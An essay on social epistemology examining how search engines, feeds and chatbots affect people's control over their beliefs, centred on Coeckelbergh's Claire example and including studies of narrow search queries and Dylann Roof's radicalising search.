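# Algorithms as epistemic technologies, and Coeckelbergh's account of epistemic agency

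## Algorithms as sources of belief, and what control over belief means

Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots determine a large part of what people read, and people take much of it as knowledge about their health, their neighbours and their governments. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through one another, now also studies these programs. One of its newer questions is whether they give people more or less control over what they believe. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) argues that they can give people less. His central example is a woman who wants to drop a racist belief.

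A man who eats two eggs every morning might ask a search engine whether he should stop. The program selects pages that match his words from an index of the web and ranks them by estimates of relevance and quality. The results might include a hospital's advice page, a newspaper story about a new study and a site run by egg producers. He can see who published each page, and he still has to choose which to read and make up his mind.

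On a social media feed, he can get an answer, or several, without asking a question. Last week he lingered on two videos about cholesterol. A recommender algorithm, a program that uses data about past behaviour to select and order content for a user, now groups him with other people who lingered on such videos and shows him more of what held their attention.

A chatbot composes an answer using a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that writes in ordinary language by calculating which words are likely to go together. The man gets a paragraph of advice with a caveat or two. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so selecting and ranking still happen, but he doesn't see them. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, describes this as a collapse of searching, evaluating and synthesising into a single step, and argues that the user hands over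 the job of assessing who is an authority as well as memory work. A list of links leaves the reader to compare sources, whether or not he does, while a finished paragraph mostly doesn't leave that to him.

### What makes a technology epistemic

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and Ramón Alvarado is the source of the label "epistemic technology" for AI. The preprint of *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (Alvarado, 2022) described AI methods as "exclusively and intrinsically designed to enhance our capacities as knowers". The journal version softens "exclusively" to "primarily" and gives three marks of an epistemic technology. People design and use it in contexts of inquiry, it works on epistemic content such as data, and it does so through epistemic operations such as analysis and prediction. Alvarado similarly separates a carburettor's purpose (mixing fuel with oxygen), its workings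 (moving valves) and its setting (the engine it allows to run).

The three marks exclude many technologies. A laboratory's light switch and coffee machine both help research along, but helping inquiry isn't enough to qualify. Medicines work by chemistry and belong to the context of care. A hammer drives nails. Someone might object that an abacus could be built out of hammers, but Alvarado answers that it would still have to be built. The hammer as it stands can't do an abacus's job, so the two differ in more than how they are used. A microscope comes closer because it serves inquiry by sharpening perception, but it doesn't analyze what it shows. Alvarado allows that there are other epistemic technologies, but AI stands out among them because it has all three marks at once.

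An epistemic technology can be inaccurate. A broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew because what people made it for determines what it is, and Alvarado uses "epistemic" in a sense that allows for failure. Even a plainly false model counts, and a chatbot that invents a study about eggs is an epistemic technology working badly. Calling a technology epistemic therefore doesn't imply that it is reliable. A companion paper, *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, applies this point to trust. Alvarado argues there that the only trust that could suit AI is trust in it as a provider of information, unlike the trust a patient places in a doctor's care, and leaves open whether AI deserves even that.

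The feed is hard to classify as an epistemic technology. Its recommender algorithm analyses data and makes predictions, which are two of the marks of such a technology. But people mostly open a feed for company or amusement, and it is a stretch to call that a context of inquiry. Coeckelbergh's vocabulary fits the feed better. Instead of using Alvarado's label, Coeckelbergh writes of "epistemic-technological environments", which algorithms help to create and in which people form beliefs, whether or not they came to find anything out.

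### Beliefs acquired from a machine that writes

Suppose the man believes the chatbot's paragraph. Philosophers have two established categories for beliefs acquired from an outside source, and Freiman (2023) argues in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that this belief fits neither.

An instrument-based belief comes from relying on a read-out. The amount of fuel in a car's tank moves the needle on the gauge, and a driver deciding whether to believe it asks whether the gauge and her eyes are working. This method doesn't apply to sentences. The man's paragraph contains statements that he can dispute, and it comes from software and the writing of a great many people, whereas the gauge's reading has a simple mechanical cause.

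A testimony-based belief comes from relying on another speaker's word. This category accounts for content that comes in sentences, but most philosophers who write about testimony assume that the speaker is a person. Freiman finds that they make three assumptions: the speaker must intend to tell the hearer something, be answerable for its truth, and be someone with whom the hearer can have a relationship of trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker therefore classes automated railway announcements as fake testimony, even when the voice sounds human. Freiman proposes a third category, the *technology-based belief*, whose source is not human, as with a gauge reading, but whose content is in natural language, as with testimony.

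Green, another philosopher, thinks beliefs taken from machines don't need a category separate from testimony. Such a belief can have the same content and standing as one taken from a person, it draws on the same ability in the hearer, and it feels no different. Freiman answers that calling both testimony would credit machines with intentions and answerability, which conflicts with the accepted view in social epistemology. This is more a reason of convenience than a refutation, since the accepted view might be wrong. Freiman openly prefers extending the field's concepts to discarding them. In the thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell instead models AI systems as testifiers.

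Freiman rejects the cleverer suggestion that the paragraph is the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into the training data, because those people never intended to tell the man anything about his breakfast. Treating the chatbot itself as the collective knower would humanise it. In either case, calling the output group testimony obscures the responsibility of the engineers and companies who ought to answer for the product. The chatbot also differs from a weather model, because the man reads its output himself, whereas the public never handles a weather model's output and trusts meteorologists to interpret it.

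The category distinguishes the chatbot from the other two programs, because a search result or a post usually leads to something a person wrote. It doesn't tell him when to believe what he reads. The distinction is also becoming less clear. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of roughly 9% of published US news articles. A reader who clicks through to the newspaper may acquire a technology-based belief without knowing it.

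### Whether anyone controls their beliefs

*Epistemic agency* is the control a person can exercise over forming and revising their own beliefs. *Belief revision* is changing or dropping a belief one already holds, in the light of evidence or reflection: the man thought eggs were bad for him, read the hospital's page, and stopped thinking so. (Marchal and colleagues also apply the word "epistemic" to agents that are AI systems. Coeckelbergh's concern is with the human kind.)

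Many philosophers doubt that people have any control over what they believe. Someone offered a large sum to believe, right now, that eggs grow on trees could say so but couldn't believe it. The view that people can at least sometimes choose what to believe is called *doxastic voluntarism*, and most of the sceptics start by rejecting it. Kearl's *Epistemic Control Without Voluntarism* quotes several of them. William Alston held that believing at will is psychologically impossible. Bernard Williams thought the problem was conceptual, because a belief purports to represent reality, and if I knew I had produced one by willing it, true or not, I could hardly regard it as a belief. Others argue that asking whether to believe something is just asking whether it is true, which leaves nothing to choose, or that a belief is a state, like being tall, rather than an action. In the bleakest version of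 this view, as Kearl puts it, people have as much control over their thinking as over their digestion.

Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, argues that people have reasons for what they believe and change their minds, but that believing involves no activity beyond that. *Husserl on Epistemic Agency* quotes Setiya's concession that forming beliefs and losing confidence are "dynamic phenomena", though a phenomenon can be dynamic without involving agency. Hilary Kornblith, who elsewhere called epistemic agency "nothing more than a bit of mythology", raises a different objection in *Epistemic Agency*. The philosopher Ernest Sosa had used agency to explain why we can judge beliefs as good or bad at all. Kornblith argues that other parts of Sosa's theory already explain this, so the appeal to agency is unnecessary.

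The main reply to the sceptics is that agency requires only that a person can respond to reasons. On this view, a belief that follows the evidence is under the person's control in the way that matters, whether or not they could have willed a different one. Kearl compares two cases. Tia draws 99 balls from an urn of 100, sees that all are black, and becomes confident that the last one is too. Ham draws the same 99 balls, but then a hammer hits him on the head at just the angle needed to produce the same confidence. Tia's confidence comes from a conditional belief she already held, that the last ball is black if the first 99 were, and this belief was itself sensitive to what she saw. Neither of them chose what to believe, but Tia reached her confidence through her own thinking, while Ham's merely happened to him.

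In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion considers both sides and gives two arguments against the sceptics. The sceptics argue that we are responsible for our beliefs only if beliefs are exercises of agency, and that since they aren't, we aren't responsible. Simion accepts the first premise but argues that we are responsible, because people constantly criticise one another for bad beliefs, and those criticised defend themselves with reasons instead of dismissing the criticism as out of place. Simion concludes that beliefs are exercises of agency. The second argument is that some states involve a person's agency. Sitting in a chair and wearing a hat do, in a way that being tall does not, and belief could be a state of this kind.

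The chair example is a pretty good reply to the comparison with height. The argument from criticism looks shakier, because Kornblith's point was that we can evaluate beliefs without appealing to agency, and someone who accepts that will want to know why blame is different. Simion's best evidence here is probably that people defend themselves by giving reasons, which nobody expects of a faulty thermometer.

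Simion then amends the standard reply. A racist or sexist who ignores good evidence is not responding to reasons, and it would be odd to excuse him for that. Simion's test is therefore whether someone has an unobstructed capacity to respond to evidence, even if they use it badly. A pianist under water keeps the capacity to play but can't exercise it. Police who keep a suspect awake for days until he confesses similarly obstruct his capacity to respond to evidence. Lying to him about the evidence doesn't obstruct it, because his reasoning still works normally on the false information. On Simion's account, he exercises his agency even as the police wrong him.

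This is a problem for the claim that a feed diminishes epistemic agency. If a skewed supply of posts is like the lie, someone who reasons sensibly from it exercises full agency and is just mistaken. If it is like the water, his agency is diminished. Simion counts bad surroundings among the obstructions, and says that an environment full of misinformation can impair a person's ability to know. But she also holds that someone who knowingly looks for answers there is to blame for the result. Coeckelbergh puts less weight on the individual. On his "medium voluntarist" position, how far people can change their beliefs depends partly on what they want and partly on their surroundings.

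The argument about algorithms mostly doesn't depend on settling this dispute. As Kearl notes, even the sceptics concede that people have indirect control over their beliefs, since they can decide to do more research before making up their minds. In the stock example, someone who wants to believe that the light is on can walk over and flip the switch. *A Case for Epistemic Agency* adds a slower kind of indirect control, in which people refine the habits by which they form beliefs and so affect those beliefs "neither directly nor specifically". Search engines, feeds and chatbots affect both kinds, because they influence which research is easy to do, what it turns up, and what habits people get into. The man can't will himself to stop worrying about eggs, but he can look it up, and these systems affect what he finds when he does.

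### Missing voices, discredited voices, and too many voices

What happens may depend on the social setting, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose definitions Coeckelbergh adopts, distinguishes two kinds. In an *epistemic bubble*, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. In an *echo chamber*, members have learned to distrust outside voices because insiders actively discredit them. Suppose the man's feed fills up with enthusiasts for an all-meat diet. If no dietitian ever appears in it, he is in a bubble. If the enthusiasts have also convinced him that cereal companies pay dietitians to mislead people, he is in an echo chamber. A dietitian's video would give him a new reason to weigh if he were in the bubble, but in the echo chamber he would take it for the lie he was told to expect. An algorithm that only selects posts could produce the bubble by itself. An echo chamber also requires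 someone to discredit outsiders, though a feed can spread that person's words widely.

Both settings also exist outside the internet, and the internet also lets people leave them. Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, try to account for both facts. They define epistemic agency a little differently, as the capacity to take responsibility for one's own beliefs and for what one contributes to the shared supply of information. Early optimists thought the internet would increase this capacity because it made information easier to get. Gunn and Lynch don't deny that it did, but they argue that some uses of the internet undermine people's agency, and their ability to exercise it responsibly, even as the same uses increase it in other ways.

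According to Coeckelbergh, responsible agency means updating on new evidence and treating other people as possible sources of it, which takes a certain lack of arrogance. He adds that online life makes it easy to sort people into one's own group and the rest, and that personalisation fits the information to the reader. It also gets harder to tell whether a stranger deserves belief, and sometimes there is too much to read. The man with the eggs can find the original studies in a minute, which his grandfather could not have done, but he can also find forty pages that contradict one another, by authors he has no means of judging.

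A chatbot spares him the forty pages. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this, and calls it "Epistemia" when plausible language stands in for evaluation, so that a user has an answer without having done the work of judgement. The paper attributes this to the architecture of generative systems, which it argues have no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. That is too sweeping, since current chatbots can look things up and revise an answer based on what they find. The point about the user holds up better, because it applies even when the answer is correct. If the man has a sound paragraph about eggs but doesn't know what makes it sound, he has very little basis for deciding which to believe when another chatbot or a relative tells him the opposite.

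## Claire, who wants to drop a racist belief: Coeckelbergh's argument

Claire grew up in a racist community and came to believe that people with white skin, like hers, are superior to everyone else. Later she learned that no scientific evidence supports this. Can she now drop the belief, or at least stop using it when she decides how to treat people?

The philosopher Patrick Bondy invented Claire for a debate about duty and belief, not about computers. Bondy (2015), in *Epistemic Deontologism and Strong Doxastic Voluntarism*, wanted to reconcile three plausible claims that conflict: there are beliefs we ought to have and beliefs we ought not to have, we have no voluntary control over our beliefs, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't control. If the last two are true, Claire has no duty to give up her racist belief. To avoid this conclusion, Bondy separates an active aspect of belief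 from a passive one and applies the "ought" only to the active aspect.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens an online discussion of Bondy's later book, explains how he develops this. Belief is a feeling that something is true, or a disposition to have that feeling, and people can't choose their feelings. Acceptance means taking something as a premise when working out what to think or do, and Bondy holds that this is voluntary. So Claire might go on feeling superior for years and still refuse to rely on that feeling when she reads a job application. *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, which is about loyalty between friends, compares acceptance to regulating an emotion, because a person has to keep suppressing the influence that a belief would normally have on her thinking, and this takes effort and self-control over time.

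### From democracy to belief revision in general

In *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022), Coeckelbergh borrows the example of Claire, moves it online, and uses it in an argument about citizenship. Voting has little point unless voters have some control over the political beliefs they vote on. Someone brainwashed by an authoritarian regime can mark a ballot, but she isn't exercising political agency. In a richer form of democracy, where citizens also deliberate or fight out their disagreements in public, people must also reflect on their beliefs and be willing to change them. A technology can therefore damage democracy by weakening people's control over their beliefs, even if it never shows anyone a falsehood.

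Claire appears late in that paper, in a passage about statistics. By 2025 Coeckelbergh has made her his central example and widened the question from political beliefs to the revision of any belief. He assumes that she wants to change, and he describes three ways AI could make this harder for her. He uses "AI" to mean machine learning, mainly in social media and search engines.

*Direct manipulation* is deliberate. Someone who wants racism to flourish uses AI to profile social media users, finds Claire and sends her racist propaganda. In a 2023 lecture from University of Oxford Podcasts, the propaganda is political advertising for Donald Trump, and the example is based on Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to target American voters in 2016. Experiments are needed to determine whether such targeting changes many minds.

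*Epistemic bubbles* usually form without anyone intending them. Claire's feed selects what fits her history as a white supremacist, so she hears from white supremacists and doesn't come across other views. Because she enjoys the company, she also feels less need to question her own views. If she also learns to distrust outsiders, she is in an echo chamber. Coeckelbergh concedes that some studies find people meeting plenty of opposing views online, and in the lecture he called this research inconclusive.

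The *defaulting of statistical knowledge* is his own addition. AI makes correlations plentiful and easy to find, so people meet them first and have less reason to look for causes. Claire comes across a statistic showing that white people in her society are more successful. The statistic may well be true, but she takes it as a sign of superiority, although being white doesn't make anyone more able. Coeckelbergh seems to have had doubts about this route. He told his Oxford audience twice that he was "not so sure" about it and asked for their views, but he kept it in the 2025 paper.

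The 2022 paper also discusses a danger of fakery that the later one mostly leaves out. In 2019 someone altered a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to stammer drunkenly through a speech. Fact-checkers soon exposed it, but it got millions of views. Coeckelbergh is less concerned about the viewers who believed it than about people who know that such videos exist and so stop trusting their own eyes. He suggests that they may feel "epistemic shame", after the philosopher Günther Anders's term for the embarrassment people feel beside machines more perfect than they are. People feel outmatched by software that can fake anything, whereas a human liar has roughly the same abilities as they do. They may then rely on machines, and so on the experts and officials who run them, to tell true from false. Coeckelbergh adds that the shame is partly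 a mistake, because the deceiver is always a person using AI.

People may be less vulnerable than this argument implies. The philosopher Neil Levy's *Response to Commentators*, a reply to critics of his book *Bad Beliefs*, cites research suggesting that people are fairly good at detecting deception. They are easiest to fool when they have no other relevant information and don't care enough to check, but Claire does care. This only partly answers Coeckelbergh, since someone who is never fooled can still lose confidence in what she sees.

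### The argument in steps

Neither paper sets the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A person controls a belief only to the extent that she can revise it in practice, and not merely in principle.
2. To revise it in practice, she needs to meet evidence and views that count against it, have grounds for trusting them, and put in the effort of thinking them through.
3. People now form many of their beliefs in environments that AI helps to create.
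4. Such an environment can keep contrary evidence away from a person, lead her to distrust it, or surround her with material that is easier to find and absorb. This can happen with or without anyone intending it.
5. When it happens, she finds the belief harder to revise.
6. So AI can reduce people's control over their beliefs, which is their epistemic agency.
7. People want this control, and both moral responsibility and democracy depend on it.
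8. So there is good reason to protect it, through education, regulation and wider social change.

The argument depends mainly on Premise 1. Someone who thinks of agency as a capacity, as Simion does, can say that Claire keeps all of her agency as long as nothing stops her from reasoning properly, however little she has to reason about.

Premise 4 is about what can happen, and only observation could show that it does happen, or happens often. Coeckelbergh is open about this. In 2022 he describes his aim as providing conceptual arguments and draws attention to his own "if" and "in so far", and his 2025 thesis is that AI "may" affect belief in these ways. A survey that found varied views in nearly every feed would therefore show that the situation he describes is rare, but it wouldn't refute him. For the same reason, nobody can learn from the argument alone how worried to be.

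### Free to change, at a price

Coeckelbergh argues that revising the belief would take Claire a good deal of work, while keeping it takes none. He doesn't think AI takes away anyone's free will, and Claire can still reflect, look for evidence and change her mind. He connects this difference in effort with what Michael Lynch calls "Google-knowing", the quick and easy kind of knowledge that comes from looking things up. People who rely on it get out of the habit of reasoning and of asking how one piece of information bears on another.

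The Syndicate discussion includes a different case, that of a man called Ron. Ron knows that it would be stupid for the United States to invade Iran, and that if it would be stupid, the country shouldn't do it. But after years of right-wing radio and television, he can't bring himself to believe that the country shouldn't invade. Bondy replies that if Ron really can't believe this, he resembles a man under the influence of a drug, and the norms of reasoning no longer apply to him as an agent on this question. If Ron is only biased, they still do. Claire is closer to the biased Ron, because media have made a conclusion harder for her to reach, but not impossible.

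Bondy holds that a choice can demand a great deal of someone and still be voluntary. He thinks he could even accept that the Earth is hotter than the Sun, though probably not for money; it might take an enemy threatening to set off nuclear bombs around the world. Coeckelbergh could agree and still say that it matters how much the choice demands. If a town moved its only polling station ten miles into the countryside, every resident would still be free to vote, but it would be odd to say that their control over the council was unaffected.

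Coeckelbergh himself compares AI's influence to nudging, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for arranging people's options to favor one choice while leaving them free to make another. For example, a supermarket can display organic food prominently without stopping anyone from buying other food. He says AI changes people's "epistemic architecture" in a similar way, so that the racist belief becomes Claire's default. In 2022 he put this in terms of Isaiah Berlin's negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others. Claire has this freedom in full, but influences she doesn't notice still compromise her autonomy.

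The comparison fits manipulation better than it fits bubbles, because a nudge has a designer who wants a particular result and a bubble usually doesn't. Claire is also worse off than the shopper, who can see the crisps two aisles away. She can't see the posts that never reached her, so she doesn't know how much she is missing.

Coeckelbergh's "medium voluntarist" view isn't really a position in the traditional dispute over whether people can believe at will, since someone who denies that they can could still agree that Claire's success depends partly on her own effort and partly on her surroundings. Coeckelbergh also calls his position "medium sceptic", because he doesn't expect Claire to question everything she learned as a child. He allows that some beliefs are worth keeping as part of oneself and that there are wrong times to doubt. For example, a man telling his partner that he loves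 her needn't stop to examine whether he does.

The belief is also part of Claire's story about who she is. According to Coeckelbergh, she wants to become the kind of person who doesn't hold it, and to tell her life story without it. She might replace it with a belief in basic human equality and keep other convictions that she thinks define her. He asks how AI affects this change but doesn't really answer. One plausible effect is that a recommender algorithm, which works from past behaviour, keeps recommending content that suits the person she no longer wants to be.

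He also suggests that Claire would find the change easier if she let a moral belief, that racism is wrong, influence what she believes about the facts. This is riskier than he makes it sound, because a white supremacist also has moral convictions and could let them protect his beliefs from evidence. The suggestion is safer if the moral belief gives Claire a reason to look for evidence, or to keep the racist belief out of her decisions in the meantime.

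### Claire's odds

Made-up numbers can illustrate what Claire loses. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the belief is true, or odds of 9 to 1, and then sees four independent items in her feed. A counter-item, such as a geneticist's explanation of where the old race science went wrong, is three times as likely to turn up if the belief is false as if it is true, so it divides her odds by 3. A confirming item is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the belief is true as if it is false, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5.

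| What Claire sees | How she treats it | Her odds afterwards | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Four counter-items | At face value | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One counter-item, three confirming items | At face value | About 10 to 1 | 91% |
| One counter-item, three confirming items | Ignores the confirming items as products of the filter | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Four counter-items | Suspects fakery, so each divides her odds by only 1.5 | About 1.8 to 1 | 64% |

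Claire almost drops the belief after seeing four items that count against it, but she keeps it after seeing the filtered feed. The feed stops her from changing her mind but hardly makes her more racist, since her confidence in the belief rises only from 90% to 91%.

Claire follows the same rule in the filtered feed and the open one, taking each item at face value and adjusting her odds accordingly. On Simion's account, she probably loses evidence in the filtered feed but keeps all her agency, because her reasoning works equally well in both. Coeckelbergh would answer that she has less control in practice, since whoever or whatever selected the items determined the result.

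For this answer to work, agency has to mean ease of revision *in response to good evidence*, including evidence that Claire would rather not hear. Suppose a feed hid every item that confirmed her belief, good or bad, and showed her only items against it. She would drop the belief with almost no effort. If agency were just ease of revision, this feed would provide a great deal of it, and so would a feed that made it easy to abandon a true belief. The problem is easy to miss in Coeckelbergh's example because Claire is trying to move towards the truth.

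Claire's agency is clearer in the case where she ignores the confirming items. She sees the same posts as the Claire who ends at 91%, but she ends at 75% because she knows that the feed picks posts to suit her. Her own understanding makes that difference, but it doesn't get her to 10%, because knowing about a filter doesn't supply the posts it removed. To reach odds of 1 to 9, she would have to find three more counter-items herself. The Claire who takes everything at face value would have to find four, and even then she would only get down to about 1 to 8. These searches are one way to measure "harder", because Claire needs them only in the filtered feed. So she first loses evidence, and this becomes a loss of agency to the extent that she can't easily notice or fill the gap.

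The last row relates to Coeckelbergh's worry about fakery. Claire gets the same four counter-items as in the open feed, but she gives each less weight because she no longer trusts what she sees. She ends at 64% instead of 10%, even though nobody has deceived her. General distrust tends to leave people with whatever they believed first, including racist beliefs like Claire's.

This calculation leaves some things out. If the three confirming posts all repeat one claim, Claire should count it once, which would put her odds at 4.5 to 1, or 82%. She also already knows that science doesn't support her belief. Some of her initial confidence presumably comes from habit and loyalty to the people who raised her, and evidence may not change that part at all.

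### Nobody chooses where they start

Claire's parents and neighbours did more to make her a racist than any algorithm. Everyone gets their first beliefs, and their first ideas about whom to trust, from surroundings they didn't choose. Either people can have epistemic agency despite this, in which case it is hard to see why an algorithmic feed should be a special threat to it, or they had no such agency for the feed to diminish.

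Levy mostly accepts the second option. He thinks it is "not far from the truth" to say that beliefs happen to people. We can direct our attention and gather evidence, but our existing beliefs determine how we do so. When a critic objected that people have some control over their own information, Levy replied that they exercise that control in light of what they already believe. On his view, having reliable surroundings is good luck. He even accepts that white supremacism can be rational for someone if everyone she has reason to trust endorses it and she has seen little evidence against it.

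Coeckelbergh can grant most of this, because he never claimed that Claire could think independently of her surroundings. His complaint requires only that mistakes are easier to correct in some surroundings than in others. Levy agrees, and wants people to look after the information environment, though he is pessimistic about the results. On Levy's view, Claire is not to blame, but her feed may still be a bad one. His view does challenge Coeckelbergh's use of the word "agency", since Levy would say only that the feed gives her poor evidence.

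A personalised feed that works from Claire's history also uses the belief she wants to drop, or at least the traces of it in her behaviour, to select the evidence she sees next, whereas a racist village's library has the same books whatever she borrowed last week. How strongly real feeds do this is an empirical question.

### When a nudge is a reason

In his comparison with nudging, Coeckelbergh assumes that nudges bypass people's reasoning. Levy disagrees, arguing that a nudge is a recommendation and that people who go along with it are responding to a reason. When an employer sets a default option in a retirement plan, staff understand it as a suggestion about how to balance income now against income later. Following it is no more mindless than taking a friend's advice about a restaurant. If the same is true of a feed, a post at the top of Claire's screen comes with a recommendation, and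 she is reasonable to give it some weight.

Levy qualified this in response to his critics. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes pointed out that people also make something prominent in order to criticise it, and he agreed. Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi argued that a nudge respects autonomy only if it is transparent, so that people can tell what it is for and resist it. Levy answered that context usually makes the purpose clear. But he admitted that he had neglected the question of who designs nudges, and that people may have good reason to distrust one that serves someone else's interests.

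That admission is very useful to Coeckelbergh. A default savings rate is fairly clearly advice about saving. But a post reaches the top of Claire's feed because people like her lingered on similar posts, so its position is evidence about what holds their attention. If she reads it as advice about what is true, she is mistaken about what the position shows, though she isn't being irrational. In the worked example, this mistake separates the Claire at 91% from the Claire at 75%. Levy seems right that a nudge can be a reason. But then it matters a great deal whether people know what kind of reason they are getting, and the makers of a feed may not tell them.

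### Harder than what?

Coeckelbergh doesn't say clearly what he is comparing with when he says "harder". If Claire had stayed in her village with no internet and no new evidence, she would still be 90% confident. The filtered feed leaves her at 91%, which is hardly worse, and if she takes the filtering into account, she does better online than at home. The filtered feed looks disastrous only when compared with the open one.

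Coeckelbergh's concessions make the problem worse. He accepts that AI offers people more information. In 2022 he noted that small communities and closed organisations produced bubbles long before computers did, and that television has done so too. He also allows that Claire might want to change because of contradictory information she found on the internet, in which case the technology that makes it harder for her to revise her belief also prompted her to try.

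Coeckelbergh's baseline should be what the same technology could do with a different design, rather than the past. To use the past, he would have to show that people used to revise their beliefs more easily. He offers no historical evidence for this, and it is probably false for someone with Claire's upbringing. Comparing designs also fits his interest in policy, since nobody proposes a return to the past. His conclusion would then be the milder claim that AI leaves people with less control over their beliefs than it could, which may be true even if they have more control than their grandparents had.

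### What he would change

Coeckelbergh makes three proposals. He wants schools and other institutions to teach people to use varied sources, including scientific ones, and to interpret what AI gives them. He wants governments to regulate powerful companies and states, so that they can't use AI to manipulate beliefs or take advantage of people who already have little epistemic agency. And he thinks neither measure will succeed without wider efforts against inequalities of wealth and power, because some people benefit from keeping others' beliefs as they are.

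The 2022 paper gives more practical detail. In it, Coeckelbergh recommends lessons on the limits of statistics, and practice in doubting one's own beliefs and understanding other people's. He wants platforms to change their algorithms to disrupt bubbles, but doubts that companies will do this voluntarily while they profit from some of the effects. He also suggests a legal right to training in how to reflect on one's beliefs online, and notes that there are no political institutions able to govern AI globally.

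Lessons about filters might lower Claire's confidence in the belief from 91% to 75%, and further if they also taught her to search for what was missing. A rule that opened up her feed could lower it to 10% without requiring any special skill from her. Social change would affect her starting point. If she had grown up undecided, the same filtered feed would have left her at about 53%. Of the three proposals, opening the feed helps most on these invented numbers, which counts somewhat against relying mainly on users' education.

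But this assumes that Claire gives the counter-items some weight. Coeckelbergh concedes that a more varied diet of information may not work for people in echo chambers. If her community has taught her that scientists lie about race, the geneticist's post won't divide her odds by 3. It may leave them unchanged or even raise them. Levy thinks people's beliefs respond quickly when the sources they regard as authoritative change, and more gradually as they get to know and respect people who think differently. If Claire is in an echo chamber, a friend or relative who has given up the belief might influence her more than any number of posts from strangers.

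## Checking a belief with a search engine

In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The Southern Poverty Law Center (2015), or SPLC, which tracks hate groups, quoted the online manifesto in which he explained how he had come to his views. He wrote that he kept hearing about Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager whom George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, had shot dead in 2012. He read the Wikipedia article and decided that Zimmerman was in the right. This prompted him to search Google for "black on White crime", and he wrote that he had "never been the same" since. The first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about Black people murdering white people.

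Roof's lawyer told the jury that all of Roof's motivation came from the internet. The SPLC later partly blamed Google's algorithm, in *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018).

Roof's account, which he largely repeated to FBI agents after his arrest, is fair evidence about the order of events but weaker evidence about causes. To know that the search made him a racist, we would have to know what he would have believed without it, which Roof didn't know either. He had already taken Zimmerman's side when he typed the phrase, and he told the agents only that "for some reason" the article made him type it. The author of a manifesto also has a motive to say he stumbled on the truth. Even people with no such motive remember their reading badly. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* notes that online media use is hard to recall, particularly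 when people reach the news through a search engine or social media.

Even if the search did change Roof, it wouldn't follow that Google had ranked the pages badly, and nobody can now check the ranking. According to KPBS's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google For Information About Race?* (2017), an NPR story, court documents date the search only to around 2013, and no public archive keeps old search results. NPR's reporters tried the phrase in December 2016 and January 2017. The first page included several white supremacist sites, one in second place, along with an article from The Root that took a very different view. The Council of Conservative Citizens didn't appear. By then the murders had probably changed what people wrote and searched for on the subject, so the test is a poor guide to what Roof saw.

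Google didn't comment on Roof's case, but its spokesperson told NPR that the company doesn't endorse the views of hate sites, that search reflects what is on the internet, and that Google removes results only in limited cases, such as illegal content. This explains why such sites were in the index, but not why one of them ranked second, because Google determines the order of the results.

### From a question to a page

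A search can narrow what someone sees at several points, each of which looks harmless by itself. People tend to word their questions to fit what they already think, and autocomplete may then finish the phrase. When NPR's reporters typed only "black on", Google's top suggestion was the phrase Roof had used. *A Virtue Epistemology of the Internet* (Heersmink, 2018) describes typing "vaccines" and getting "vaccines cause autism" among the suggestions.

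The engine then looks for pages that match the words. If one side of a dispute uses a phrase much more than the other, its pages will match best. Time reported that since Zimmerman's trial, the Council of Conservative Citizens had concentrated on what it called an epidemic of black-on-white crime, so Roof had typed the group's own slogan.

The search engine then ranks the pages. Google's PageRank algorithm estimates a page's importance from the number and quality of the links that point to it, which measures its standing among other websites and only indirectly its accuracy. The engine may also adjust the order to the user's location and search history. Finally, the user clicks on a result, usually one near the top. The psychologist Robert Epstein told NPR that the first two results get half of all clicks. A person who has read one page has picked up its vocabulary and may use it in the next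 query.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested much of this sequence in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people stated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the slant of each search term. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were slanted, and the slant correlated weakly with the person's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people searched about a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of. Only 8% of these people said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, so most apparently wanted to find out and slanted their searches unintentionally.

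Leung and Urminsky tested whether slanted questions matter by randomly assigning 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). To check whether the phrase alone had influenced them, the researchers showed the same page of results to 251 people who thought they were seeing results for different caffeine searches. Their beliefs didn't differ.

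In one study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

These differences are large, but the experimenters had given people opposite queries, and most people type something fairly neutral on their own. A further study with 751 people gives a better idea of the everyday effect. Half searched about caffeine in their own words and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Taken at face value, the reported slopes (0.64 and 0.55) imply that two people who began four points apart on the seven-point scale would end about 2.6 points apart after their own searches and 2.2 after the broad one. People mostly kept their prior beliefs whatever they typed, and the slant of the query accounted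 for only about 7% of the link between their beliefs before and after.

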